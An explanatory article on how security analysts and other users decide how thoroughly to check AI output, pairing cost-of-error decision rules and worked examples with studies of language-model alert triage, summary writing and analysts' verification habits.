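# How practitioners match their checking of AI output to the cost of error

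## What does it mean to check AI output in proportion to the cost of error?

People who work with AI tools check some of what the tools produce and accept the rest. Checking, or verification, means finding out whether an output is right before acting on it, for example by opening its sources or redoing the task by hand. A user who checked everything would lose much of the time the tool had saved, so users check more carefully where acting on a wrong output would do more damage and where they expect the tool to make mistakes. A programmer may run a throwaway script without reading it but review a change to the payment system line by line. Lawyers, doctors and people planning a holiday make similar choices. Computer security shows the practice especially clearly because security analysts judge many small cases, most of which are harmless, but a few of which would be ruinous to get wrong.

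### An alert marked harmless

Suppose an employee's account logs in from Cologne and, forty minutes later, from Singapore. Nobody travels that fast, so a detection rule raises an "impossible traveler" alert. An AI assistant looks up the second login's IP address, matches it to the company's own VPN (the encrypted connection staff use to reach internal systems from elsewhere) and marks the alert as harmless. The analyst on duty can accept that verdict and close the alert in seconds, or first open the one record the assistant cited to confirm that the address is the company's. The analyst can also investigate fully by calling the employee, tracing what the Singapore session opened and searching other accounts for the same address.

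This analyst works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Analysts triage alerts, which means sorting them by whether they are real and how urgent they are. The login is an invented example, but the software exists. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One interviewee, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already applied a language model to impossible-traveler alerts.

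No security team can investigate every alert in full. Prophet Security's *The Broken Timeline*, a marketing page from a company that sells AI for this work, puts the average manual investigation and response at 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, one analyst gets through eight to sixteen alerts in an eight-hour shift. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large operation faces tens of thousands a day. Even if the vendor's figure is several times too high, most alerts will get a brief look or none.

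Triage can go wrong in two directions. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *false positive* as benign activity classified as malicious and a *false negative* as malicious activity classified as benign. In a false positive that one manager described to Thurner and colleagues, a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look like data theft to anyone who does not know the schedule. Such an error takes up some of the analyst's time. If the assistant wrongly clears the Singapore login, an intruder holds a working password, and the closed alert may get no further review. The interviewees thought this second error was far worse, and as they hand more decisions to language models, they worry less about false alarms and more about missed attacks.

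In this work, analysts ask language models for help, and software uses them to issue verdicts on alerts. Singh and colleagues studied how analysts ask for help in a single SOC, where 45 analysts put 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that 31% of the queries involved understanding, analysing or generating commands, and another 22% involved writing or editing text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), describing the same study, notes that the analysts still made the decisions themselves. An analyst who asks what an obscure command does still has to judge the alert. When the software has already judged it harmless, the analyst has to decide how much to trust that verdict.

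Tsegai and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, triage 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario, using five common ways of organising a model's searches and reasoning. Of those alerts, 225 belonged to the attack, and all five arrangements dismissed at least 40.4% of them as harmless. An analyst who accepted every "harmless" verdict from the best arrangement would have been right about 92% of the time, because harmless alerts far outnumbered attack alerts, but would have missed about four in ten of the attack alerts. Attacks are rarer in most live SOCs than in this sample, so a higher share of the dismissals there would be correct even if the tool caught no larger share of the attacks.

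The researchers' redesign cut the 40.4% to 3.1% with the same model. Newer models have also done much better, though on an easier test. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified every real attack in one dataset and 46 of 50 false alarms. GPT-5 reached 97.1% accuracy on another dataset but caught only four of its five real attacks. The test was easier because each alert came with the relevant recording of network traffic, whereas GPT-4.1 had to find its evidence. The latest models still dismiss real attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), Canale ran Google's Gemini models on alerts from a simulated company network. They cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about three. But of the 39 attacks that earlier stages of the system had detected, Gemini 4 removed 12 from the analysts' queue, and a smaller Gemini model removed 17.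 A tool that removes so many false alarms is hard to give up, even though it is risky to leave unchecked.

### Bromiley's three claims

Matt Bromiley, who responds to security incidents and teaches at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, gave the usual answer to this dilemma in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* in July 2026. He advised practitioners to learn a tool's "failure profile" and to verify "in proportion to what being wrong costs you". He added that a classroom can teach much of this, but not "how much doubt a given output has earned".

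Bromiley speaks from practice, but he also has a stake in the subject. Prophet Security's *Ghosts in the Machine*, an announcement for a discussion about AI in security work, lists him under the company's research and development, and the company's *Prophet AI Blog* advertises its AI agents for investigating alerts. Such a company gains if customers believe that people can manage AI's mistakes, and a training institute gains if they believe that courses help. Still, he is frank about how often the tools fail. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports that about two-thirds of practitioners had followed AI guidance in the wrong direction at least once in a year. His advice is best read as an experienced professional's opinion. It contains three claims, and a reader could accept any one and reject the others.

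**Users should learn the failure profile.** A failure profile is a user's working knowledge of which tasks and inputs a tool gets wrong, how often and in what way. Bromiley's rough version is that AI tools do well on structured problems and badly on novel judgments that depend on context. The nightly backups are an example, since the model lacked a fact about the company that every employee in the SOC knew. Tsegai and colleagues found a more specific pattern in a setup where GPT-4.1 alternated between reasoning and searching. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches had returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search had returned something. An empty search shows only that one query found nothing, but the model tended to treat it as evidence that the alert was harmless. An analyst who knows this can start by checking the search results behind a "harmless" verdict.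 Learning a failure profile only works if the tool's errors follow a pattern that lasts long enough to learn.

Bromiley advises users to verify AI output in proportion to the cost of an error, and he pairs this advice with a failure profile of the tool. Without that profile, an analyst following the advice would examine every alert from an important server, including the thousands that the assistant handles without trouble. An analyst who had only the profile would chase likely errors that do not matter. Bromiley uses "in proportion" loosely, since he does not suggest that doubling the possible loss should double the time spent checking.

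**A classroom can teach only part of this.** Bromiley says an instructor can teach failure modes, what to verify before acting, and how to run a system in parallel. Parallel running means letting the tool and the existing method handle the same cases and comparing the results, long enough to see where the tool drifts. He thinks no lecture can give students a sense of how far to doubt the particular output on the screen. Students get that through repetition, and good training "compresses those reps into a place where being wrong is cheap". Unlike the advice about effort, this is a factual claim about how people learn, and he supports it only with his experience as an instructor, not with a test. The rest of the advice would stand even if this claim were false.

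### Checking, probability and trust

Bromiley calls the part that can't be taught "calibration", a word that already has several meanings. Calibrated checking here means matching the effort spent on checking to the chance of an error and its cost. The cost of error is the loss if someone acts on a wrong output, including irreversible harm. Over-reliance is accepting outputs with less checking than their error rate and cost of error warrant. People can also check too much, for example by spending an hour on each backup alert while the queue grows.

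Calibrated checking is a policy for many outputs, so one bad result does not show that the policy is wrong. An analyst who accepts an AI's verdict that an alert on a spare test machine is harmless, and later learns that it was an attack, may still have decided well because little was at stake. Designers can build the same policy into software. The redesigned system that Tsegai and colleagues tested needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to a human, because a dismissal is final. It made an average of 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before passing one on, while the five older arrangements made roughly the same number in both cases.

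A person or a model that attaches probabilities to its answers is calibrated if the answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Testing this requires counting how many of the answers marked 80% were right, so a single case is little evidence. In one investigation that Tsegai and colleagues describe, the software proposed with a confidence of 0.95 that a burst of seven mail logins was an attack, when the pattern was consistent with a mail program reconnecting. That was a mistake, but even a calibrated source is wrong in one of every twenty answers it marks 0.95. The small models that Canale trained for triage had a different weakness, since they attached a confidence of 0.9 to every answer. Even if nine answers in ten had been right, which would have made the figure calibrated, it would not have helped an analyst choose which alerts to open.

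Better probabilities would improve checking, but how much to check also depends on the harm an error would do. If a rating of "95% likely to be harmless" is reliable, an analyst can expect one such verdict in twenty to be wrong. The analyst still needs to know whether the alert concerns a screen in the canteen or the payroll database.

Calibrated trust describes the user's attitude. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that drew on work about autopilots, ships and factories, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship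 drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped. Lee and See also argued that trust should be specific, so that a person trusts each function according to its strengths instead of trusting the whole machine equally.

They distinguished trust from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it, because workload, self-confidence and the effort involved also matter. The cost of error can also make people rely differently on a tool they trust equally. Of the alerts that the redesigned system of Tsegai and colleagues dismissed, 99.3% were harmless, so an analyst who knows this should trust its dismissals highly. Suppose it dismisses two alerts at the same time, one about the screen in the canteen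 and one about the server that holds every administrator's password, and the analyst has no reason to think it worse at either kind. The chance of error is then about seven in a thousand for each. If the system is wrong about the screen, somebody has to wipe and reinstall a cheap computer, whereas a mistake about the server may let an intruder control the whole network by morning. The analyst can reasonably close the first alert at once and spend twenty minutes on the second, while trusting the tool equally on both.

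In everyday speech, people often confuse how likely an answer is to be wrong with how much harm a wrong answer would do. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about errors in ChatGPT's answers. One respondent reported trusting the information 100% when a mistake would be acceptable, but "more like 70-80%" when it had to be correct. Perhaps this person's important questions were also harder, in which case the lower figure makes sense as an estimate. If they weren't, the answers were equally reliable in both situations, and only the harm from a wrong one changed. Someone who distrusts the tool because the stakes are high may throw away a good answer that a few minutes of checking would have confirmed. The 100% for unimportant questions is too high in either case, because low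 stakes don't make an answer more accurate.

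## How much checking does a given output warrant?

Bromiley advises verifying in proportion to the cost of being wrong, but an analyst still has to decide how long to spend on a particular alert. Decision theory has a rule for this, which compares the cost of a check with the loss it would prevent on average. The rule uses four numbers: the probability p that the output is wrong, the cost L of an error, the cost c of a check (mostly the user's time), and the catch rate d, which is the probability that a check finds an error if there is one.

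Someone who acts on outputs without checking them loses p × L per output on average. If an assistant's "harmless" verdicts are wrong one time in fifty and each mistake costs $500, accepting them costs $10 per alert. A check prevents the share d of that loss and costs c whether or not it finds anything, so it pays when

p × d × L > c

A user choosing among several checks can calculate c + p(1 − d)L for each, which is the cost of the check plus the expected loss from errors it misses, and pick the one with the lowest total. Accepting the output unchecked is also an option, and its cost and catch rate are both zero. If a caught error still takes work to fix, L should include only the extra cost of finding it too late.

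*Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) recounts the statistician W. Edwards Deming's 1986 proposal that a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. This is the same rule as for AI output when the check never misses an error. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a similar rule for an AI agent that can either act or ask a human. The agent should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of asking and L is the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

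### A worked example

In this invented example, a quick check costs $2 and catches 50% of errors, and a full check costs $30 and catches 95%. A user has to decide how much to check an AI-written internal note, a "harmless" verdict on an adware alert, and a "harmless" verdict on an alert from a critical server. The table gives the average total cost of each choice.

| Output | p | L | No check | Quick check | Full check | Best choice |
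|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal note | 10% | $5 | $0.50 | $2.25 | $30.03 | No check |
| Adware alert | 2% | $500 | $10 | $7 | $30.50 | Quick check |
| Critical server alert | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 | $2,002 | $230 | Full check |

The note is five times as likely to be wrong as either verdict, but it is the only one of the three not worth checking. With these two checks available, the best choice depends only on the product pL. The quick check is better than no check when 2 + 0.5pL < pL, or when pL is above $4. The full check is better than the quick one when 30 + 0.05pL < 2 + 0.5pL, or when pL is above about $62.

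The right amount of checking rises much more slowly than the cost of an error. An error about the server costs 400 times as much as an error about the adware, but the right check takes only 15 times as much effort. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, found a similar pattern for a user who can choose any length of check. He treats checking as a search that takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, and supposes that the user loses ten minutes repairing an error they catch and 600 minutes to one they miss. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. The best checking time is a little over four minutes when 2% of drafts are wrong and about sixteen when 20% are. Ten times the error rate adds only eleven or twelve minutes because each further minute of searching is less likely to find an error.

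By the same calculation, a user who spends the optimal amount of time checking lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the tool gets 2% or 20% of them wrong. A better tool saves this user time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until the tool is so good that checking is no longer worth the time.

An analyst with a full queue may not have time for every worthwhile check. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that someone who can review only a fixed number of cases should pick those with the largest expected savings. If some reviews take longer than others, ranking cases by expected savings divided by review time gives a good order, though not always the best one.

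Checking also does more good when reviewers can fix the errors they find. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ranked 720 answers, half of them wrong, for a reviewer with time to check 144. Ranking by the risk of error alone filled nearly all 144 places with wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of them. When the ranking also accounted for impact and ease of correction, that number rose to about 102. But the remaining errors were more serious on the researchers' own scale, and in the run they broke down by type, every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence went unreviewed. A SOC shouldn't copy that ranking directly, because it is valuable to learn that a "harmless" verdict is unsupported even before anyone knows what happened.

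### When should an alert go to a human?

The same reasoning shows how sure a tool should be before it closes an alert without human review. Suppose it has marked an alert harmless, and p is the probability that the alert is really an attack. Sending a harmless alert to a human wastes C_FP, the cost of a false positive. Closing a real attack costs C_FN, the cost of a false negative. Escalating therefore costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average and closing costs p × C_FN, so escalating is cheaper when

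p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold for escalating an alert is 50%, and the tool should follow the more likely explanation. If investigating a false alarm costs $50 and missing an attack costs $10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, so the team should escalate even an alert that is 99% likely to be harmless. At the threshold, the team would investigate 200 false alarms for each real attack. This is reasonable because those 200 investigations cost $10,000, as much as missing the attack. For the same reason, a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*).

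The formula assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, however many there are, and that the person who receives an alert judges it correctly. Neither assumption holds when a team gets too many alerts. If 200 false alarms make analysts rush through the real alert and miss an attack, the harm assigned to each false alarm should include some share of the harm from that attack, and the alert threshold should rise.

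Doctors use a similar threshold to decide when to treat a patient who might be ill. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds instead of one for cases where a test is available. If the disease is improbable enough, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is probable enough, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two thresholds, where the result could change the decision. Similarly, an analyst who would disconnect a machine regardless of what the next log search found has no reason to wait for the search.

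### Delay and irreversible actions

Checking takes time, and an intruder may use that time to do more damage. Suppose an alarm about an intruder on an employee's laptop has a 30% chance of being correct. An intruder would do $1,000 of damage a minute, and an analyst needs 20 minutes for a full check. Leaving the laptop connected during the check costs $6,000 on average (0.3 × 20 × $1,000). Disconnecting it at once costs perhaps $100 in lost work if the alarm is false. The analyst should disconnect the laptop first and investigate afterwards, even though the alarm is probably false.

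Wiping the laptop would also stop the intruder, but it could permanently destroy files and evidence. If a step can be undone, L is what it takes to undo it plus any disruption in the meantime; otherwise, L is the entire loss. Once the laptop is off the network, waiting does little harm, so the analyst can check thoroughly before wiping anything.

Medicine has cases of both kinds. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. Before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, they want to be nearly certain, because the treatment is so harmful.

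L also depends on when somebody would otherwise notice the mistake. Baudin points out that a defective part disrupts assembly if workers find it there, forces them to take the product apart if they find it at the final test, and may harm a customer if it leaves the factory. Similarly, an error does less harm in a draft that a colleague will read tomorrow than in an alert that nobody will reopen.

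### When the person checking doesn't bear the loss

An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may get a reprimand, while the employer may lose its customers' data. If the analyst puts the reprimand into the rule as L, the result will be much less checking than the employer wants. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled this gap. Their worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and accept the result, or give it to an AI and check. On finding an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The worker chooses a checking effort s between 0 and 1, and gains from it what the researchers call the verification surplus:

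(1 − p_a)((b + l)p_w − C_w)φ(s) − C_v(s)

- p_a is the probability that the AI does the task correctly, so 1 − p_a is the chance of an error.
- p_w is the probability that the worker does it correctly by hand.
- b is the worker's benefit from success, and l is the worker's loss from failure.
- C_w is what it costs the worker to do the task by hand.
- φ(s) is the probability that effort s detects an error that is there.
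- C_v(s) is the cost of that effort.

This formula expands p × d × L − c. Here p is the chance of an AI error, φ(s) is the catch rate, and C_v(s) is the cost of the check. The bracketed term replaces L with the expected gain from having the worker redo a failed task. The worker succeeds with probability p_w, success is worth b + l more than failure, and the redo costs C_w.

The researchers illustrate the model with an AI that succeeds 65% of the time and a worker who succeeds 75% of the time. In arbitrary units, the worker's payoff is 8 for success and −6 for failure. Accepting the AI's work unchecked lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which reduces the worker's expected payoff by 0.1 × (8 + 6) = 1.4. A worker who is poor at checking will therefore do every task by hand if the effort is 1.3 per task, and give every task to the AI unchecked if it is 1.5. The best share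 to delegate is always none or all, because the worker's gain or loss is proportional to that share.

Skill at checking can cause an equally sudden switch. Suppose doing the task by hand costs 1.0. With the researchers' numbers, a worker who slowly gets better at checking does everything by hand up to a certain level of skill, then gives everything to the AI and checks with about three-quarters of the maximum effort. The step from unchecked to checked delegation is smoother in this example, since checking effort starts at zero and climbs quickly as skill grows.

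The difference between success and failure is worth 26 to the institution and 14 to the worker, and the institution counts only 30% of the worker's costs. When the worker whose manual work costs 1.5 stops doing it and accepts the AI's output unchecked, the worker gains 0.1 and the institution loses 2.15. The worker does this because they lose less from a failure than the institution does, not because they are lazy or have misjudged the AI.

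A better AI can leave the institution worse off. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who delegates without checking loses only 0.7 from the lower chance of success. A poor checker for whom manual work takes 1.0 in effort will now delegate the task. The AI still succeeds less often than the worker did, so the institution loses 1.0 per task. If the worker also overestimates the AI, the institution loses in a wider range of cases.

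These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of real workplaces. Huang and colleagues did fit the model to one clinician who diagnosed 38 patients. By their strict standard, the clinician was right in 17 cases when working alone and 15 with the AI's help, and the AI alone was right in 14. They infer that the clinician's checking caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, although it took up most of the time spent on each case. This estimate depends on a difference of one case, so the true catch rate could be very different. Few users have even this much evidence about how many errors their checks catch.

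An institution can close the gap by rewarding checking that it can observe, which in the model increases the range of workers who check. It can also make the worker bear more of the loss. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proves that a person will choose the socially best amount of checking if the expected penalty for an error equals the damage it does to others. If the employer discovers only one error in ten, the penalty must be ten times the damage, which few employees could pay.

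Companies that sell AI-generated answers have a different incentive, because they can lose a customer over an error. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) uses a market model to show that sellers check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose from mistakes, as in law or medicine. Sellers in the model don't check at all if future business is worth nothing to them.

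### Long outputs

So far each output has been a single verdict, but an AI-written investigation summary may contain dozens of claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) examines how much a reader learns from checking a few claims and finding them all correct. Suppose half of all summaries are entirely right and the other half contain two false claims each. The reader checks some claims at random, never misjudges one, and accepts the summary if they all pass. To be 80% sure that an accepted summary has no false claims, the reader must check 5 claims in a 10-claim summary and 40 in an 80-claim summary.

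The number grows with length because the reader has to check about half of the summary, however long it is. Flawless summaries always pass, so the reader can reach 80% only if no more than a quarter of the flawed ones pass too. A flawed summary passes when both of its false claims are in the part the reader skipped. If the reader skips half, each false claim has a one in two chance of being in that half, so both are there about a quarter of the time.

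A reader who always checks five claims learns much less from checking a long summary. With 80 claims, 88% of flawed summaries pass, and passing raises the reader's confidence only from 50% to 53%. If the number of false claims grew with length, to 16 in 80, passing would still raise confidence to 76%. A tool that makes few mistakes is therefore harder to check by sampling than one that makes many.

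Bańka and Chudziak also derive how sure the reader should be before accepting a summary. If accepting a flawless summary gains V and accepting a flawed one loses L, the probability that the summary is flawless should be at least L/(V + L). This threshold is 80% when the loss is four times the gain. When the loss is 99 times the gain, the threshold is 99%, and the reader must check 72 of the 80 claims.

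The researchers' results held when they tested them on claims from public fact-checking datasets. But they mixed the true and false claims themselves and drew the checks at random, so the test confirms their arithmetic and provides little evidence about real summaries. Readers don't have to check at random. In the "impossible traveler" case, an analyst can start with the claim that the Singapore address belongs to the company's VPN, because the verdict depends on it. Choosing claims this way helps most when only a few matter to the decision. When any of the 80 claims could do harm if wrong, a shorter summary would be easier to check.

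### Bad guesses, shared blind spots and rare disasters

Nobody on a security team knows p or L exactly. Baudin notes that even the cost of accepting a defective car part is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. Rough guesses are often good enough, though, because the best choice changes only when p or L crosses certain thresholds. In the worked example, the full check on the server alert is right for any p above about 0.03%, so the guess of 2% could be more than sixty times too high without changing the decision. The quick check on the adware alert is right for any p between 0.8% and about 12%.

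When costs are hard to estimate, people can also work backwards from p, the probability that there is a problem. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) suggests calculating (1 − p)/p, which is how many times as bad wrongly doing nothing must be as wrongly acting for action to make sense. In the paper's example, a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing an infection with symptoms. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, and the researchers judge that it wouldn't be. Similarly, an analyst who thinks an alert has a 2% chance of being an attack can ask whether missing it would be at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm, which is usually easier to answer than what a breach would cost in dollars.

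Most users estimate p from experience, but small values are hard to estimate this way. Lijo calculates that a user would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the level below which checking is no longer worthwhile. The tool's own estimate of its accuracy is a poor substitute. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared eight language models' implied estimates with their actual accuracy on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments, and the estimates were too high in 66% of the comparisons.

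It's also safer to trust a tool too little than too much. In Lijo's example, a user who believes a frequently wrong tool is ten times as reliable as it is loses about 33 minutes per task, counting the later damage, while one who believes it is ten times less reliable loses about seven. In a small experiment, he told an AI reviewer that the model writing its drafts made errors a tenth as often as it did. Compared with when it knew the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

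The catch rate is also a guess, and users are likely to overestimate it when they repeat similar checks, because an error that gets past one check often gets past the next. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives an example in which half the answers are right, and each check catches 70% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. If five such checks missed errors independently, 99.8% of the answers that passed all five would be right. If their misses are moderately correlated, the figure is 95.3%, so about twenty times as many of the accepted answers are wrong. If a tenth of the wrong answers pass the check every time, repeating it cannot raise the share of right answers among those accepted above 91%.

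Language models have blind spots for their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), researchers asked models to judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. Using a different model to check helps only partly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that errors were less correlated between models from different families, but that this did not remove the blind spot.

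A check is more likely to help if it uses different evidence from the AI's. If the company's list of VPN addresses is out of date, a second model that reads the same list will probably clear the Singapore login again, whereas a phone call to the employee doesn't depend on the list. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a cheap automatic test that shares a tool with the AI and becomes less reliable when that tool does. In the model, once a fault in the tool is likely enough, the user should stop relying on the test and use an independent check instead. If that check costs more than it would save, the best choice is not to check at all.

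The rule is harder to apply to rare disasters. Suppose each "harmless" verdict that an analyst accepts unchecked has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong and leading to a $50 million loss. This adds $5,000 to the expected loss per alert, more than the entire $4,000 for the server alert in the worked example. If the chance is one in a million, it adds only $50. The amount of checking then depends mostly on a number that nobody can measure. Past checks can hardly distinguish the two cases, since by Lijo's formula it would take about 30,000 checks with no such error to show that the chance is below one in 10,000.

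The rule also treats a one in 10,000 chance of losing $50 million as no worse than a certain loss of $5,000. A company that would go bankrupt from the larger loss has good reason to pay more than $5,000 to avoid the risk. Errors can also occur together, since one flaw in a tool may produce the same wrong verdict on hundreds of alerts in a night. In such cases, reducing L may be more reliable than estimating p. For example, an assistant without permission to delete backups can't delete them by mistake, however often its verdicts are wrong.

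## How do security analysts check AI output?

Security analysts were checking automated alerts long before language models. When a detection rule raises an alarm, an analyst investigates whether anything is wrong, and usually the alarm is false. *99% False Positives*, a 2022 interview study of 21 practitioners by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, takes its title from this complaint. According to a review of this research by Thurner and colleagues, analysts spend so much time confirming that alarms are false that they risk overlooking real attacks. However, Kokulu and colleagues found in 2019 that practitioners did not see false positives as their main problem and were more concerned about mismatches within the organisation, such as managers' focus on metrics.

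This work continued after the arrival of machine-learning tools, which learn from data what an attack looks like. Interview studies published between 2020 and 2023, with six to 21 practitioners each, found that few SOCs had adopted such tools. Practitioners thought that the alarms were unreliable and that nobody could test the models well enough for a high-security environment (e.g. Mink and colleagues, *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, 2023).

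Validating alarms helps analysts catch false alarms but not missed attacks. When a rule fires wrongly, an analyst sees the alert and can dismiss it, but a rule that fails to fire leaves nothing to look at. When a language model marks an alert as harmless, there is a record of it, but somebody has to decide to open it. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one security chief told Thurner and colleagues.

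### Observed behaviour and self-report

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) read the questions that analysts at the security company eSentire typed into GPT-4 during live investigations. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) gave Google's analysts AI-written summaries of past incidents and measured what the analysts changed. Neither team watched an analyst decide whether to accept a "harmless" verdict from the AI.

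The other evidence is what practitioners say about themselves, including the interviews by Thurner and colleagues and the SANS survey that Bromiley wrote up. *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2025) surveyed people who find and fix security flaws in software. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts on Reddit's security forums.

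| Study | Period | AI tools | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | May 2023 to March 2024 | GPT-4 | Observed: 3,090 queries from 45 analysts in one SOC |
| Kramer and colleagues | July to December 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Observed: experiments with 18 analysts and 50 incidents, plus a short questionnaire |
| Nath and colleagues | December 2022 to September 2025 | Mostly ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot products | Self-report: 892 Reddit posts |
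| Kholoosi and colleagues | March to May 2025 | Mostly ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot | Self-report: 60 practitioners, 51 of whom used AI |
| Thurner and colleagues | January 2025 to April 2026 | General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini | Self-report: 25 interviews in 17 organisations |
| Bromiley | Published July 2026 | Many, most often Microsoft Copilot | Self-report: 536 security and IT professionals |

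Both studies that observed analysts used models that are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current tools, though the analysts' habits may have changed less. The self-reports are more recent, but people have a reason to exaggerate how much they check, and Thurner and colleagues warn that their interviewees may have done so. Kholoosi and colleagues recruited through a website for freelancers and had to throw out seven of the 67 completed surveys, three of them because the respondents had apparently let an AI write the answers.

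### Ways of checking an answer

Security analysts most often have someone who knows the subject read and judge the output. When Kholoosi and colleagues asked how practitioners verify a language model's answers, they counted 29 references to expert review, 18 to published security standards, 17 to comparison with a second tool, and 17 to tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment for trying out attacks safely. These are counts of mentions, so they don't show what share of people use each check. The checks also varied in rigour. One respondent wrote that almost everything AI-generated needs scrupulous fact-checking, while another wrote, "if it makes sense to me, I trust it in some limited way".

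A sandbox test is one of the stronger checks on the list because it supplies evidence that the model didn't have. Reproducing the attack shows that the flaw is real, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the flaw is imaginary, since the sandbox may differ from the real system or the tester may have missed a step. One respondent's team nevertheless treats any exploit it can't reproduce as a false positive. GPT-4.1 made much the same mistake when it took a search that returned nothing as a sign that an alert was harmless.

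People interviewed by Thurner and colleagues described similar routines. In one SOC, experienced staff cross-check the model's output by hand. Another interviewee cited a rule that two people must approve a playbook, the written procedure for handling a type of incident, before the team may use it. Some wanted a second model to check the first for mistakes. Interviewees also recommended safeguards they didn't have. Almost all brought up systems that look up relevant documents before the model answers, but only one mentioned using one.

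Many interviewees wanted the model to give its reasoning and sources so that they could verify its verdicts. Two others objected, one because the citations are not always reliable and the other because a model can argue well for a wrong conclusion. Both objections concern readers who read the explanation and check nothing else. In the "impossible traveler" case, the assistant's argument that the Singapore address belongs to the company's VPN takes a few seconds to read, but it adds no evidence. Opening the company's list of VPN addresses takes a little longer and could show that the argument is wrong.

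### What checking costs

The Google experiments give the most detailed account of how analysts check AI output. When an investigation ends, an analyst writes a short summary for managers, auditors and lawyers. Kramer and colleagues had Gemini write such summaries from the investigators' notes on 50 real incidents. They then showed analysts each one beside the summary a colleague had written at the time, without saying which was which. In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human version 61% of the time. The analysts found factual errors in 42% of the AI summaries and 4% of the human ones, and one complained of "hallucinations" in a summary written by a person.

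In a second experiment, analysts corrected 75 of Gemini's drafts. They reported fixing at least a few factual errors in 44 of them and typically changed about a quarter of the text. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that analysts spent most of their time on both tasks reading about an unfamiliar incident. One participant found hunting for errors mentally taxing but expected to find them faster in a familiar case. If so, the person who ran an investigation can check its summary faster than somebody who didn't.

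The AI summaries also left out important details in 35% of the comparisons, and in 62% of those about malware. Omissions are harder to spot than invented details, which often look odd or contradict something, so the analyst has to check the notes for what is missing. Writing a summary by hand requires this review, and one analyst valued the task as a chance to confirm that the investigation had answered its original questions. Someone who only edits a draft may lose that check on their own work.

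Two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier experiments then compared edited drafts with the original human summaries, and preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons. This suggests that a model and a careful editor can produce better summaries together, although the original writers may have been more rushed. The researchers did not count the errors that the editors missed, so the share they caught is unknown.

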